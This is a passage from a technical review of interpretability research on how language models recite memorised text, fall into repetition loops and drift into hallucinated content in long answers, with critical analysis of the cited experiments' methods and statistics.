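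In one of the researchers' examples, the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, one recited token depends on the trigger and another does not. The end of the sentence, where the Dursleys say they are "perfectly normal, thank you very much", illustrates how this could happen. Many words could follow "they were", so predicting "perfectly" requires information specific to this book, whereas predicting "much" after "thank you very" requires almost none. In general, the tokens that did not depend on the trigger often depended on nearby structure instead, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one. In passages without a clear structure, tokens depended on more of the trigger, especially its rarer words.

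A prompt doesn't have to match the original exactly to trigger recitation. Pythia-6.9B still recited the end of the sentence when the prompt put the Dursleys at number ten or on Oak Street. When the prompt called them Kingsley, the model instead wrote that they were the proud parents of a baby boy. Huang and colleagues conclude that an abstract state spread over several tokens, rather than one particular phrase, triggers the recitation.

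### Whether memory hands over to ordinary prediction

The falling share of trigger-dependent tokens suggests that the model switches from memory to ordinary language modelling partway through the passage. But the patching experiment could produce the same result without a switch.

The test replaces only one location at a time, so it misses a dependence on two trigger words when either one is enough. It would therefore underestimate information spread over several tokens, which is what the researchers believe they found.

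The recited words also stay in the text and can become new triggers. Once the model has written "Privet Drive", those words may help it retrieve the next phrase as effectively as the original prompt did. The model would then still be retrieving the passage from memory throughout, but patching the original trigger would have less and less effect.

The control model is a better test of a handover. If ordinary language modelling produced most of the later tokens, the control model should predict them too. It predicted only a quarter of the recited tokens overall, so training on the passage mattered for most of the others. Calculating this share at each step, alongside the dependency scores, would show how many tokens neither the original trigger nor general knowledge can explain. The model probably predicts those tokens from the words it has just recited.

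Huang and colleagues pruned neurons in GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, to stop it from reciting Shakespeare's first sonnet. Given the first three lines, the pruned model produced a different continuation. Given a longer prompt that ended in the middle of the sixth line, it continued correctly. The pruned model still had the later lines memorised, and the additional words made them accessible again. Because the longer prompt still included the opening, the result doesn't show that the additional words would have been enough on their own.

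*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open multilingual models, gives the beginning of a text a more lasting role, describing recitation as typically anchored on the initial tokens. Its developers excluded selected tokens from the training objective, and the models then showed no verbatim memorisation, even of texts they had been trained on up to 128 times. The report attributes this to the gaps left by the excluded tokens, which prevent continuous links back to the beginning. But gaps would also break a chain in which each phrase triggers the next, so the result fits both explanations.

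In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) compared starting a recitation with continuing one. They looked for points where a model's text departs from the memorised passage, and searched for the circuits responsible for each task. Circuits that start a recitation could also continue it, but circuits that only continue it could not start it. This differs from the small model of Daniels and colleagues, where each of the two circuits did badly on the other's prediction. If the starting circuit can do both tasks, the model would not need to switch after the first token. The result could also mean that continuing is the easier task.

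### How much recitation shares with ordinary prediction

Huang and colleagues also inserted activations from the treatment model into the control model to see whether it would begin to recite. Inserting the last layer's residual stream made it produce the next memorised token in 85% of cases. Interventions on individual components almost never made it produce sequences of four memorised tokens, which again suggests that no single state contains the whole passage.

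They then measured how far the control model's own weights could do the work of each layer. For an MLP layer, the score is

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

Here p_out is the success rate when the control model receives the layer's output from the treatment model, and p_in is the rate when it receives only the layer's input and computes the output with its own weights. The baseline, p_none, is the rate when the control model computes both the layer's input and its output. If the three rates were 60%, 40% and 10%, R would be 30/50, or 60%. Most MLP and attention layers scored above 50%. A few early layers scored around 30%, so training on the passages probably changed these layers most.

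Like other tests of sufficiency, this one can overstate the control model's part, because the inserted input may already contain the retrieved memory.

When Huang and colleagues froze the attention weights and trained only the MLP layers, the model could still recite an average of 40 tokens, about 80% as many as a model with all its weights trainable. This worked when the passages appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, but not once in every 50,000. Models can therefore store a passage without developing new attention heads for it.

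Huang and colleagues conclude that recitation has no dedicated weights or mechanism, and that the model remembers some of the tokens and reconstructs the rest with the same components it uses for any other text. The mechanism may vary from token to token, depending on the structure of the sentence, so there would be many small changes rather than a single switch. Their experiments don't show whether these are changes of circuit, because they didn't compare the damage from disabling a component at different steps.

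### Attempts to locate a memorisation mechanism

The opposing view is that a few components are mainly responsible for recitation. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied 442 paragraphs that GPT-Neo 125M could recite for 50 tokens from a 50-token prompt. Gradients pointed to one attention head in a low layer, which attends mostly to rare words. In one paragraph, replacing one such word, "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens.

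Stoehr and colleagues then trained the model to stop reciting a paragraph while changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This removed the memorised text more effectively than training all the weights and did less damage to other text. Training a random 0.1% did not work. But they describe memorisation as spread across layers, and their patching experiments pointed to components other than the head.

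Stopping a recitation from one prompt doesn't prove the memory is gone. Huang and colleagues tested this method and two others on prompts that were longer, shorter or slightly reworded. The table shows the average number of tokens, out of 50, that the model still recited correctly.

| Method | Original prompt | Longer or shorter prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on all weights | 19 | 35 | 31 |
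| Training 0.1% of the weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Pruning 0.1% of the neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

The last two columns use the most successful of many prompts for each passage, which accounts for some of the increase. But after either of the first two methods, the share of passages that the model could recite in full rose from 22% to 56%. The selected weights matter for producing the passage from one particular prompt, but the model can still produce it from others. Pruning left less of the text accessible, but often made the model repeat itself.

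Later work has reduced recitation by intervening in different parts of the model. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites a study by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal that did so by switching off attention in the highest layers, far from the head that Stoehr and colleagues identified. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL, choosing heads that the model didn't need for predicting Wikipedia text. The number of passages it could recite for 32 tokens fell from 5,540 to 473, while its predictions on Wikipedia text improved slightly. Removing a different set of 558 heads, chosen with another benchmark, reduced the number to 1,133. Removing 729 heads at random reduced it to 330 but ruined the model's general performance.

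Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro infer that memorisation is distributed across the heads. However, the reductions may be less specific to memorisation than they look, because one wrong token is enough to spoil an exact recitation. If an intervention leaves each token a 95% chance of being right, only 19% of 32-token passages are reproduced exactly. Removing many heads could therefore stop most recitations without affecting any component specialised for recitation.

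### A gate that fires during generation

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, tried to locate recitation in the text rather than in the network. They compare the model with a reference model that had less exposure to the passage, such as an earlier checkpoint. The signal at each token is

ω_t = log p(x_t | x_<t) − log p_ref(x_t | x_<t)

In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", a model trained on the record and a model not trained on it both predict "is", so the signal for that word is close to zero. Only the model trained on the record predicts the digits, so their signal is high. This comparison identified tokens that a model had learned from a particular text with an AUROC of 0.95, while the model's confidence alone scored 0.48, no better than guessing.

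The signal is unevenly distributed. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of positions accounted for 30 to 89% of its positive total. In Qwen3 trained on mathematics problems, positive stretches lasted 1.64 tokens on average, and 61% were one token long. A single switch from memory to ordinary prediction would produce a long stretch at the start and little afterwards. The short stretches better fit Huang and colleagues' token-by-token account, although Zhang and colleagues warn that the stretches show differences in probability, not transitions between mechanisms.

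The intervention needs the reference model only in advance, to find two directions in the residual stream of one layer. The *probe* u responds to states in which the signal tends to be high, and the *steer* v is a direction that lowers the probability of the memorised token. During generation, the *gate* opens only if the response exceeds a threshold ε. In the basic version, the state h then becomes

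h′ = h − β(uᵀh)v

where β sets the strength. At all other tokens, h stays the same. A stricter version waits until the response has exceeded the threshold at two or three tokens in a row.

The method reduced the share of test passages that Pythia-6.9B recited from 89% to 7%, but raised the model's perplexity on other text from 19.5 to 29.2. The next table shows how selective the gate was in Pythia-2.8B. Without the gate, that model recited the first 20 tokens of 66.5% of the memorised passages.

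| Consecutive tokens required | Passages still recited | Gate opened in memorised passages | Gate opened in ordinary texts | Correct predictions lost in ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2% | 96.9% | 78.4% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 89.4% | 49.7% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 22.1% | 85.2% | 31.5% | 2.0% |

The third and fourth columns count texts in which the gate opened at least once, so even a gate that opened at a random 10% of tokens would be counted in nearly 99% of 40-token texts. The directions were also derived partly from the memorised passages, so the gate may be less selective on new passages. In Qwen2.5-7B, trained on mathematics problems, the single-token gate opened in every memorised answer and every ordinary one, and made 21.5% of previously correct answers wrong. Requiring two tokens reduced this to 4.9% but left the model reciting 85% of the memorised answers.

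In another test on Pythia-2.8B, Zhang and colleagues let the gate open only at tokens within a recitation. The model recited 9.7% of the passages, compared with 8.5% when the gate could open anywhere, so nearly all of the benefit came from intervening during recitation.

This identifies useful moments to intervene, but it doesn't identify a mechanism. The steering is designed to lower the probability of memorised tokens, and it could do so regardless of which components had raised it. Zhang and colleagues say the gate doesn't show that memorised and general computation are separate.

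The effect of the single-token gate also depends on how often a record appeared in training. The gate was applied at high strength to a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on fictional personal records. For records that appeared three times, it reduced complete recitations from 77% to 1%, while accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 61% to 22%. The model still recited 84% of the records that appeared eight times. More repetition may have created additional routes to the same record, or strengthened one route so much that the correction could no longer overcome it.

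## Repetition loops

Language models sometimes write the same sentence over and over. In an example from *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a model continuing an article about lunar craters writes one sentence about a crater's age, then repeats "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" again and again. Unlike a memorised passage, the repeated sentence is already in the prefix, so the model can copy it. A separate repetition circuit might take over when the loop starts, or a copying circuit that was active all along might dominate once the prefix contains enough repeats.

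### Self-reinforcement

The standard measurements of how loops grow date from 2022 and come from a 750-million-parameter model, which is small and old by current standards. Xu, Liu and colleagues gave it texts made of one sentence repeated 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. In all three sets, over 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. They call this *self-reinforcement*.

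The effect was stronger for sentences to which the model assigned a high probability from the start. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, tends to produce such sentences. When the model continued Wikipedia articles with greedy decoding, 14.5% of its sentences were duplicates, compared with 0.25% when each token was drawn at random from the 50 most likely.

A single copying circuit could produce both the gradual rise and an abrupt start. Suppose copying adds 2 points to the logit of the repeated word after one copy, 3 after two and 4 after three. If the best new word would otherwise be 1.5 points ahead, the repeated word leads by 0.5 points after one copy, 1.5 after two and 2.5 after three, and the model is in a loop. If the new word would otherwise be 2.5 points ahead, the same 2 points are not enough, so under greedy decoding the model never writes the second copy and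 the influence of copying never grows.

The individual examples in the paper also rise almost steadily, which suggests that the averages aren't hiding sudden jumps at different copies in different sentences. A more serious limitation is that the researchers supplied the repeated text, so the results show how a model responds to repeats but not how it comes to write the first one.

Self-reinforcement also depends on training. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained the model further on artificially repeated sentences, with the loss

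−log(1 − |P(x_n) − λP(x_n−1)|)

where P(x_n) is the probability of a token in one copy and P(x_n−1) its probability in the copy before. With λ set to 0.5, the loss is smallest when the probability halves from each copy to the next. After this training, the probability of a repeated sentence fell with each copy instead of rising, and 2.85% of the model's sentences were duplicates. The model also became slightly better at predicting ordinary text. The experiment doesn't show whether the training weakened copying or strengthened something that opposes it.

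### Natural and induced loops

Loops that develop in ordinary text may work differently from loops that start with repeats in the prompt. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), Mahaut and Franzon (2025) found that two parallel mechanisms sustain repetition. They compared *natural* loops, which Pythia models produced when continuing human-written text, with *induced* loops, which followed prompts that called for copying. The copying prompts always led to a loop, while the human-written texts did so 98.9% of the time in the 70-million-parameter model and about 83% of the time in two larger ones.

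Induced loops rely on a dedicated network of attention heads that specialise gradually during training, while natural loops appear early in training and have no clearly defined circuit. In natural loops, the models pay disproportionate attention to tokens that carry little information. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that natural loops are a fallback when a model can't retrieve anything relevant from the context.

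In Pythia-1.4B, confidence was high from the first cycles of a natural loop, and many heads were active early. In an induced loop, confidence started low and rose around the second cycle, when a few heads became strongly active. Other heads increasingly counteracted the repetition. Part of the difference in confidence may come from the text, because a natural loop consists of words that the model ranked highest, and Xu, Liu and colleagues found that sentences made of such words reinforce themselves faster.

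Mahaut and Franzon also put several cycles of a loop in the prompt and then sampled tokens more randomly. Both kinds of loop continued, but induced loops mostly kept the same wording, while the repeated words changed in natural loops. This suggests that the tendency to repeat is less tied to a particular passage in natural loops.

These results support a distinction between two kinds of loop, but none of the measurements involved disabling a component. A natural loop might lack a defined circuit because many heads contribute to it, or because different texts rely on different heads and averaging hides the differences. In the 70-million-parameter model, the same two heads dominated in both conditions. The conditions also became more alike in later cycles, as confidence converged and head activity levelled off or fell. A natural loop might therefore start as a fallback and continue as copying,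 in which case any switch would come after the loop begins.

### Loops with almost nothing to copy

Models can get stuck even when there is no earlier passage to copy. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, gave 17 models only the last two tokens at every step and always took the most likely next one:

x_t+1 = argmax p(x | x_t−1, x_t)

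Vera Zúñiga started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens and counted how often it ended on a token that it then kept repeating. Eight models were *funnels*, meaning that at least 30% of the starts ended on such a token and at least 30% ended on the same token.

The census addresses a dispute about whether loops come from repetitive training data or from something in the trained network. Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M are similar in size and were trained on the same collection of text, but 43% of starts got stuck in Pythia-160M and only 5% in GPT-Neo-125M. GPT-Neo-2.7B reached the line-break token from 59% of starts, more often than Pythia-160M, but almost never stayed there. Removing near-duplicates from the training data barely changed the share of starts that got stuck in Pythia-410M (46% without the removal, 43% with it), although the model trained on the reduced data saw much of it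 twice.

These comparisons show that a model's training text and size don't fully determine whether it gets stuck. They can't show what else matters, because the model families also differ in tokenizer, data order and training procedure. They also can't refute experiments in which researchers changed the training data and saw repetition rise or fall. The result applies only to very short, unprompted inputs. With a context window of 16 tokens instead of two, four of the six models tested no longer got stuck from any start, and even nine tokens of preceding text could change a model's class. A model's class in the census is therefore little evidence about loops in long answers, and comparing models can't show whether a single model changes its circuit between two steps.

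### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, compared the two sides of a loop's start directly. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. The start, or onset, is the point where the repeated sequence appears for the second time. For every MLP neuron n they computed

Δ_n = ā_n − a_n

where ā_n is its average activation over the first 30 tokens after the onset and a_n its average over the last 30 before. A small number of neurons had very high values. In Gemma-2B, the activation of the top four increased steadily as the repetition continued. In all four models, the last layer has more repetition neurons than any other, and there is a second, smaller peak in the middle layers.

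To test whether these neurons cause loops, Hiraoka and Inui set them to zero from the onset of repetition in 100 new texts per model. This reduced loops more than disabling random neurons did, by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. They conclude that the neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem. The models' text predictions did not get much worse, so the neurons seem to matter more for repetition than for writing in general.

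The reverse intervention increased the activation of the same neurons in texts without loops. This caused more loops than activating random neurons, although activating random neurons also caused many. In one example, Gemma-2B finished its sentence and then repeated text from before the intervention. An MLP neuron can't access other positions, so attention heads must have supplied the repeated words.

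Induction heads are the obvious candidates, since Olsson and colleagues expected them to be good at repeating whole sequences. Hiraoka and Inui compared the layers in which repetition neurons and induction heads occur. In Gemma-2B, both peaks of the repetition neurons coincided with peaks of the induction heads, but in Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B there was no strong match. Sharing a layer is weak evidence of a connection, because heads can influence neurons many layers later. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* cites a causal analysis in which repetition neurons often came after induction heads in the computation and amplified their copying signal.

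The survey also describes a theory called *induction head toxicity*, in which the balance between heads shifts until induction heads dominate the logits. Removing induction heads altogether is a poor remedy, however, because it severely damages a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, as *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes.

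The heads that do most of the copying may also change as repeats accumulate. *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) reports that induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B differ in how they attend when several earlier copies each contain a candidate for the next token. Even if different heads do most of the copying at the tenth copy than at the second, they could still be following the same rule.

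### What keeps a loop going

Attention changes when a model enters a repetition loop. *Circular Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that reason in writing, reports that attention normally concentrates on the first tokens and the most recent ones. When repeats fill the recent text, attention to it rises abnormally, which makes the model more confident in repeating again. In a loop described in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), attention alternated at regular intervals between the current chapter and other parts of the book. But text that repeats at regular intervals would produce periodic attention even if the model used the same attention heads throughout.

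Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, explain why such a pattern can be stable. In many transformers, the attention score between positions t and i depends on their contents and on the distance between them:

s(t, i) = Σ_j q_t,jᵀ R(ω_j(t − i)) k_i,j

Here q and k are the query and key, split into pairs of numbers indexed by j, and R rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the distance t − i. Suppose a loop repeats every P tokens. The query at t is then nearly the same as the query at t − P, and the key at i is nearly the same as the key at i − P. The distance is also the same, so s(t, i) ≈ s(t − P, i − P), and each cycle has nearly the same attention scores as the one before. This argument assumes the loop already exists, so it explains why a loop persists but not how it starts.

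Their intervention, LoopGuard, changes the key-value cache, not the weights. It monitors the last 256 tokens for low variety, high compressibility and long runs of very confident predictions. If at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists, it removes the keys and values of the repeated text. It keeps those of the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older text and some of the recent text outside the loop.

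Xu, Wu and colleagues tested it on prompts designed to cause loops, including requests for structured data and for repeated self-correction. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a loop, with the range across Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B.

| What stays in the cache | Structured data | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 93.5–94.7% |
| First tokens and a recent window | 100% | 97.2–98.4% |
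| Tokens that received the most attention | 100% | 99.8–100% |
| LoopGuard's selection | 1.3–1.7% | 2.3–2.7% |

A run counted as a loop only if it also reached nearly the maximum of 2,500 tokens, so a model could repeat itself for a while without the run being counted. LoopGuard intervened 4.8 times per run on average, so loops often returned or one intervention was not always enough.

Some effect was inevitable, because a transformer carries forward only the text and what it has computed from it. Comparing the methods is more informative. Discarding old text while keeping the recent repeats did not help, but removing the repeats did, so the stored repeats probably sustain the loop. However, LoopGuard also thins out the rest of the text. Removing the same number of other entries at the same moments would show how much of the effect comes from the repeats. Pruning throughout the run, instead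 of only after a loop had formed, still left 79.8% of runs in loops.

LoopGuard's success doesn't show which components read the stored repeats. Removing the repeats would take away the input to an induction circuit that had been active from the beginning, but also to a circuit that became active only at the onset.

### Testing the start of a loop

To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would have to measure copying before the loop begins, at points where the model could have repeated itself but didn't. Suppose the crater article had already said "The South Crater is located", and a later sentence started with "The South Crater is" but continued with "old". Disabling the induction heads at the later "is" would show how much they had raised the score of "located". If the effect is about as large as at the start of the loop, the copying circuit was active all along. If it is close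 to zero before the loop and large once the loop begins, the circuit became important only then. Either result is possible, because an earlier copy is available at both points.

The components that produce new text need the same test. The researcher would identify them before the loop begins, then disable them inside the loop and measure the highest score among the words that would break it. If that score fell, the components would still be active but outweighed, and the loop would be a change of balance. For the loop to be a change of circuit, these components would need to have no effect inside it, and the copying heads would need to have had no effect before it began. As in any test for a switch, each text needs its own analysis.

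Literature searches have found no study that disables the same components before and after a natural loop begins. Hiraoka and Inui measured activations both before and after the onset, but they selected neurons that were more active afterwards and disabled them only from the onset. Xu, Liu and colleagues tracked probabilities from one repetition to the next without examining components. The early rise in probability and the gradual rise in neuron activity fit a change in the balance between mechanisms better than a sudden switch from one to another.

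This conclusion is best supported for loops induced by repeated text. To test natural loops, a researcher could disable the heads that sustain induced loops, first in the second cycle only and then in the tenth only. If this breaks the loop only in the tenth cycle, copying has replaced whatever mechanism started the repetition.

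## Long answers that turn from supported to invented content

A long answer can start with facts and continue with inventions. A model asked about a minor composer may give the right birthplace, then invent a teacher, a prize and a place of death. Researchers call this *hallucination*, whether the content is false or just unsupported by a document supplied with the prompt. Hallucinated tokens come in stretches, and one invented claim often follows another. Some researchers infer that the model has entered a different state. If so, the switch would happen at the first invented token.

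A single mechanism can produce the same pattern. Suppose the recall circuit adds 5 points to the logit of a stored fact, while the model's general associations with composers always add 2 points to "Vienna". If the model has stored that a composer was born in Graz, it writes "Graz" as his birthplace. If it has stored nothing about his death, recall adds nothing and the model writes that he died in Vienna. The same components operate in both cases, and only the stored facts differ. Inventions would then cluster where the model has stored little, which in a biography is probably among the more obscure details towards the end.

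A change of circuit is more plausible when the model works from a document, because it could copy the supported details and take the invented ones from its weights. Similarly, the pointer-generator network invented details when Wilber and colleagues made it generate more and copy less.

### The first invented token

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured how uncertain models are when an invented passage begins. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model-written summaries, descriptions and answers based on supplied material, in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages. For four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they recomputed the logits for every token and tested how well measures such as entropy separate hallucinated tokens from the rest. The AUROC for entropy was close to 0.8 at the first token of a hallucinated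 passage, but barely above chance (0.5) at later tokens.

An uncertain token followed by confident ones does not by itself show that a model has switched mechanisms, because entropy was also highest at the first token of the short factual answers that Sok and colleagues studied, and many of those answers were right. Snel and Oh compared the first hallucinated tokens with supported tokens from anywhere in the text, most of which continue a phrase that has already begun. They also grouped supported tokens by position, but did not align them with the start of a claim. Comparing the first hallucinated tokens with the first tokens of supported names, dates and numbers would be fairer and would probably shrink the difference.

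*Entropogram-Guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reasons about images. Entropy rose by an average of 0.245 at the first hallucinated token in 763 answers, compared with 0.012 at randomly chosen positions in 465 correct answers. Over the whole reasoning process, correct answers had higher entropy than incorrect ones, so the model was not more likely to be right when it was more confident.

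A model's uncertainty can fail to distinguish individual supported claims from hallucinated ones. In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 200 open-ended prompts. They split the answers into single claims, checked each one with Google searches and compared 223 supported claims with 223 hallucinated ones. Neither token probability nor entropy did better than guessing at predicting which claims were true. This held whether they averaged over all tokens, took only the most uncertain ones or looked only at tokens in names and other entities.

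Qin and colleagues explain this by noting that a token's probability reflects confidence in a wording, and the same fact can have many wordings. A model may split its probability between "born in Graz" and "a native of Graz" even if it reliably gives Graz as the birthplace. A classifier trained on the model's internal vectors did better, with a balanced accuracy of 74% (chance is 50%). However, those vectors were recorded while the model judged a finished claim in a new prompt, so the result is weak evidence about the model's internal state when it wrote the claim.

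### Persistence that comes from the labels

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, described the annotators' labels in RAGTruth as a chain with two states, supported and hallucinated. The probability that a hallucinated token comes next is about 0.0044 after a supported token, or roughly once in 230 tokens, and 0.907 after a hallucinated one. A token is therefore more than 200 times as likely to be hallucinated if the previous token was, so hallucination seems to start rarely but tend to continue once it has started.

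Much of this persistence comes from the way people annotate text, because annotators mark passages and not separate tokens. Take the invented phrase "a heated pool on the roof with views of the sea" in the description of a hotel that has no pool. If each word is one token, a single wrong decision produces 11 hallucinated tokens, and 10 of them are followed by another. That gives a persistence of 10/11, or 0.909. In general, the persistence is

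q = 1 − 1/L

where L is the average length of a marked passage, so 0.907 says only that the passages are about 11 tokens long. It would be the same if every invented passage arose independently of all the others.

Itkin also tested whether earlier labels help predict the next one. Each additional label, up to four, improved the fit by less than 0.35%. Itkin concludes that the two-state chain fully describes the dynamics of hallucination, but it describes only the dynamics of the labels, and models with quite different internal mechanisms could produce texts with the same label statistics.

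If hallucination changed a model's output abruptly and visibly, a monitor should detect it quickly. Itkin tested monitors that used 33 features of each token, including text statistics and the model's token probabilities. In theory, the best monitor of these features would need about 1.3 tokens to raise an alarm, if allowed one false alarm per 100 supported tokens. The fastest monitor tested needed 11.5 tokens, about the length of a passage, and caught only 24% of the onsets. The features did not include internal activations, so a switch could still occur inside the network without clearly affecting these features.

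### Whether one invented claim leads to the next

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint, counts claims in the Qwen3 models' long answers to prompts on 401 topics, which is necessary to find out whether hallucination persists beyond a single passage. A Claude model with web search extracted the claims and checked them. The table covers answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

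| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |

Chakrabarti calls this *hallucination snowballing*, a term from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024). In their account, a model commits itself early and then defends a claim that it could recognise as false if it saw the claim separately.

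Chakrabarti concludes from the growing ratio that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models. But from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the difference stays at about 20 percentage points, and the ratio grows because larger models make fewer errors after supported claims. The paper's measure of how much answers deteriorate from start to end is also relative. It rises from 49% in Qwen3-1.7B to 153% in Qwen3-32B, although the share of unsupported claims increases by a similar amount in both, from about 38% to 57% in the smaller model (19 points) and from about 11% to 28% in the larger one (17 points).

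The table doesn't show that the first invented claim causes the second either. Consecutive claims are often about the same thing, such as a little-known opera, and a model that has learned nothing about the opera will probably get both wrong. Restricting the comparison to answers with both kinds of claim removes only some of this effect, because a single answer can cover both things the model has learned about and things it hasn't. A more direct test would replace an invented claim with a true one, leave the rest of the text unchanged and see whether the next claim improves. Even then, the improvement could come from the changed input rather than a switch of mechanism, since any mechanism that reads the earlier text will use the false statements in it.

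In these mixed answers, half of Qwen3-8B's claims that followed an unsupported claim were supported. If each unsupported claim marked a switch to another mechanism, the model would have to switch back very often.

### Risk relative to a stronger model

Chakrabarti proposes that a hidden quantity, called *risk*, links one invented claim to the next. It compares the probabilities of the model, p_M, with those of a stronger model, p_O. For each possible next token x, the disagreement is

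δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

The average of δ over the tokens the model might write is the KL divergence between the two models. The risk is the variance of δ, or how unevenly the disagreement is spread over those tokens. Together they make up the average squared disagreement:

E[δ²] = KL(p_M ‖ p_O)² + Var[δ]

Suppose a model has written that the composer died in, and that he really died in Graz. The probabilities below are invented.

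| Next word | Model | Stronger model | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Graz" (right) | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.56 |
| "Vienna" (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 2.71 |
| "Austria" (right but vague) | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The average disagreement is 0.61 and the risk is 1.96, most of it due to "Vienna". The model's own three probabilities don't indicate that "Vienna" is worse than "Austria", so Chakrabarti argues that no method that reads only the model's probabilities can detect risk. Because risk depends on two models, it can also change when the stronger model gets the answer right at one token and not at the next, even if the weaker model does the same thing at both.

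At the first token of the first unsupported claim, entropy, average disagreement and risk all jump. In four Qwen3 models, the rise in entropy halves within 0.2 to 0.9 tokens, while the rise in the square root of the risk takes 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to halve. Chakrabarti describes a model that has regained its confidence while the danger remains, but the levels at which the curves settle suggest that most of the danger passes too. The square root of the risk almost returns to its level before the claim, settling 0 to 9% above it, while entropy settles 11 to 45% above its earlier level.

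Chakrabarti also sorts tokens into three regimes by fitting a three-state statistical model to the same measurements. Average disagreement, entropy and risk are all low in the *grounded* regime and all high in the *diverged* regime. In the *precarious* regime only the risk is high, so the model is confident but unreliable. In Qwen3-14B, 40% of the tokens between two unsupported claims were precarious, compared with 23% of those between an unsupported claim and a supported one. The difference was smaller in Qwen3-8B (44% and 38%) and slightly reversed in Qwen3-1.7B (45% and 47%).

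These regimes are groups of output probabilities, and none of the measurements comes from inside the network. A statistical model fitted with three states will always return three, whether or not the network works in three different ways.

*Semantic entropy* measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same prompt several times. It was 28 to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another one than for the first unsupported claim in a run. Chakrabarti takes this as evidence that the model's uncertainty does not reflect later inventions. The scoring method may explain the difference more simply, because it classifies each of the other answers as confirming, contradicting or not addressing the claim. If an invention is so specific that none of the other answers address it, they count as unanimous and the entropy is zero.

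### Changing probabilities with a stronger model's help

The strongest evidence in the preprint comes from an intervention. At points where the stronger model is confident of a token that the weaker one underrates, Chakrabarti replaces the weaker model's probabilities with

q(x) ∝ p_M(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

where μ is the average disagreement. The first term in the exponent penalises tokens whose disagreement is far from that average, and ν keeps the average itself unchanged. The value of λ determines how far the risk falls.

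In six models from three families, this reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74%. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the share fell from 35% to 13%. Each figure comes from the best of several settings, chosen afterwards, and four of the models were tested on only 20 to 23 answers. In those four, increasing the risk instead had almost no effect or made matters worse. This control suggests that the benefit does not come merely from disturbing the text and letting the model write something else.

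Keeping the average disagreement constant is meant to stop the stronger model from passing on the right answer. In the composer example, reducing the risk by a quarter changes the probability of "Graz" from 0.40 to 0.16, of "Vienna" from 0.30 to 0.24 and of "Austria" from 0.30 to 0.59. Graz, the correct city, loses more probability than Vienna, the wrong one. The risk of an error still falls because the model is more likely to give a vague answer that both models rate as acceptable. Chakrabarti reports that the length of the answers hardly changed and the number of claims changed by less than 10%, but neither figure measures how specific the claims were.

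In a second test, the researcher applied the intervention only between two consecutive unsupported claims, which prevented 21 to 60% of the second ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researcher selected answers in which the second claim was unsupported, making the error rate without the intervention 100%. Letting the model continue again from the same point would also have produced some supported claims. In Qwen3-8B, 61 to 67% of the second claims were still unsupported after the intervention, whereas in the earlier table, 50% of claims after an unsupported one were unsupported without it. The two sets of answers differ, so this doesn't prove that the intervention failed, but a group of unmodified continuations would have been a better control.

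Even a perfect result would not identify an internal mechanism. The intervention acts on the probabilities after every attention head and MLP layer has run, so it would have the same effect whichever components had raised the probability of "Vienna". It also changes the prefix for all later steps. An improvement in later claims therefore shows that the words a model writes, or the stronger model's guidance on them, affect what follows. Chakrabarti says the work does not identify any component and leaves the search for one to future research.

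### One prompt with two outcomes

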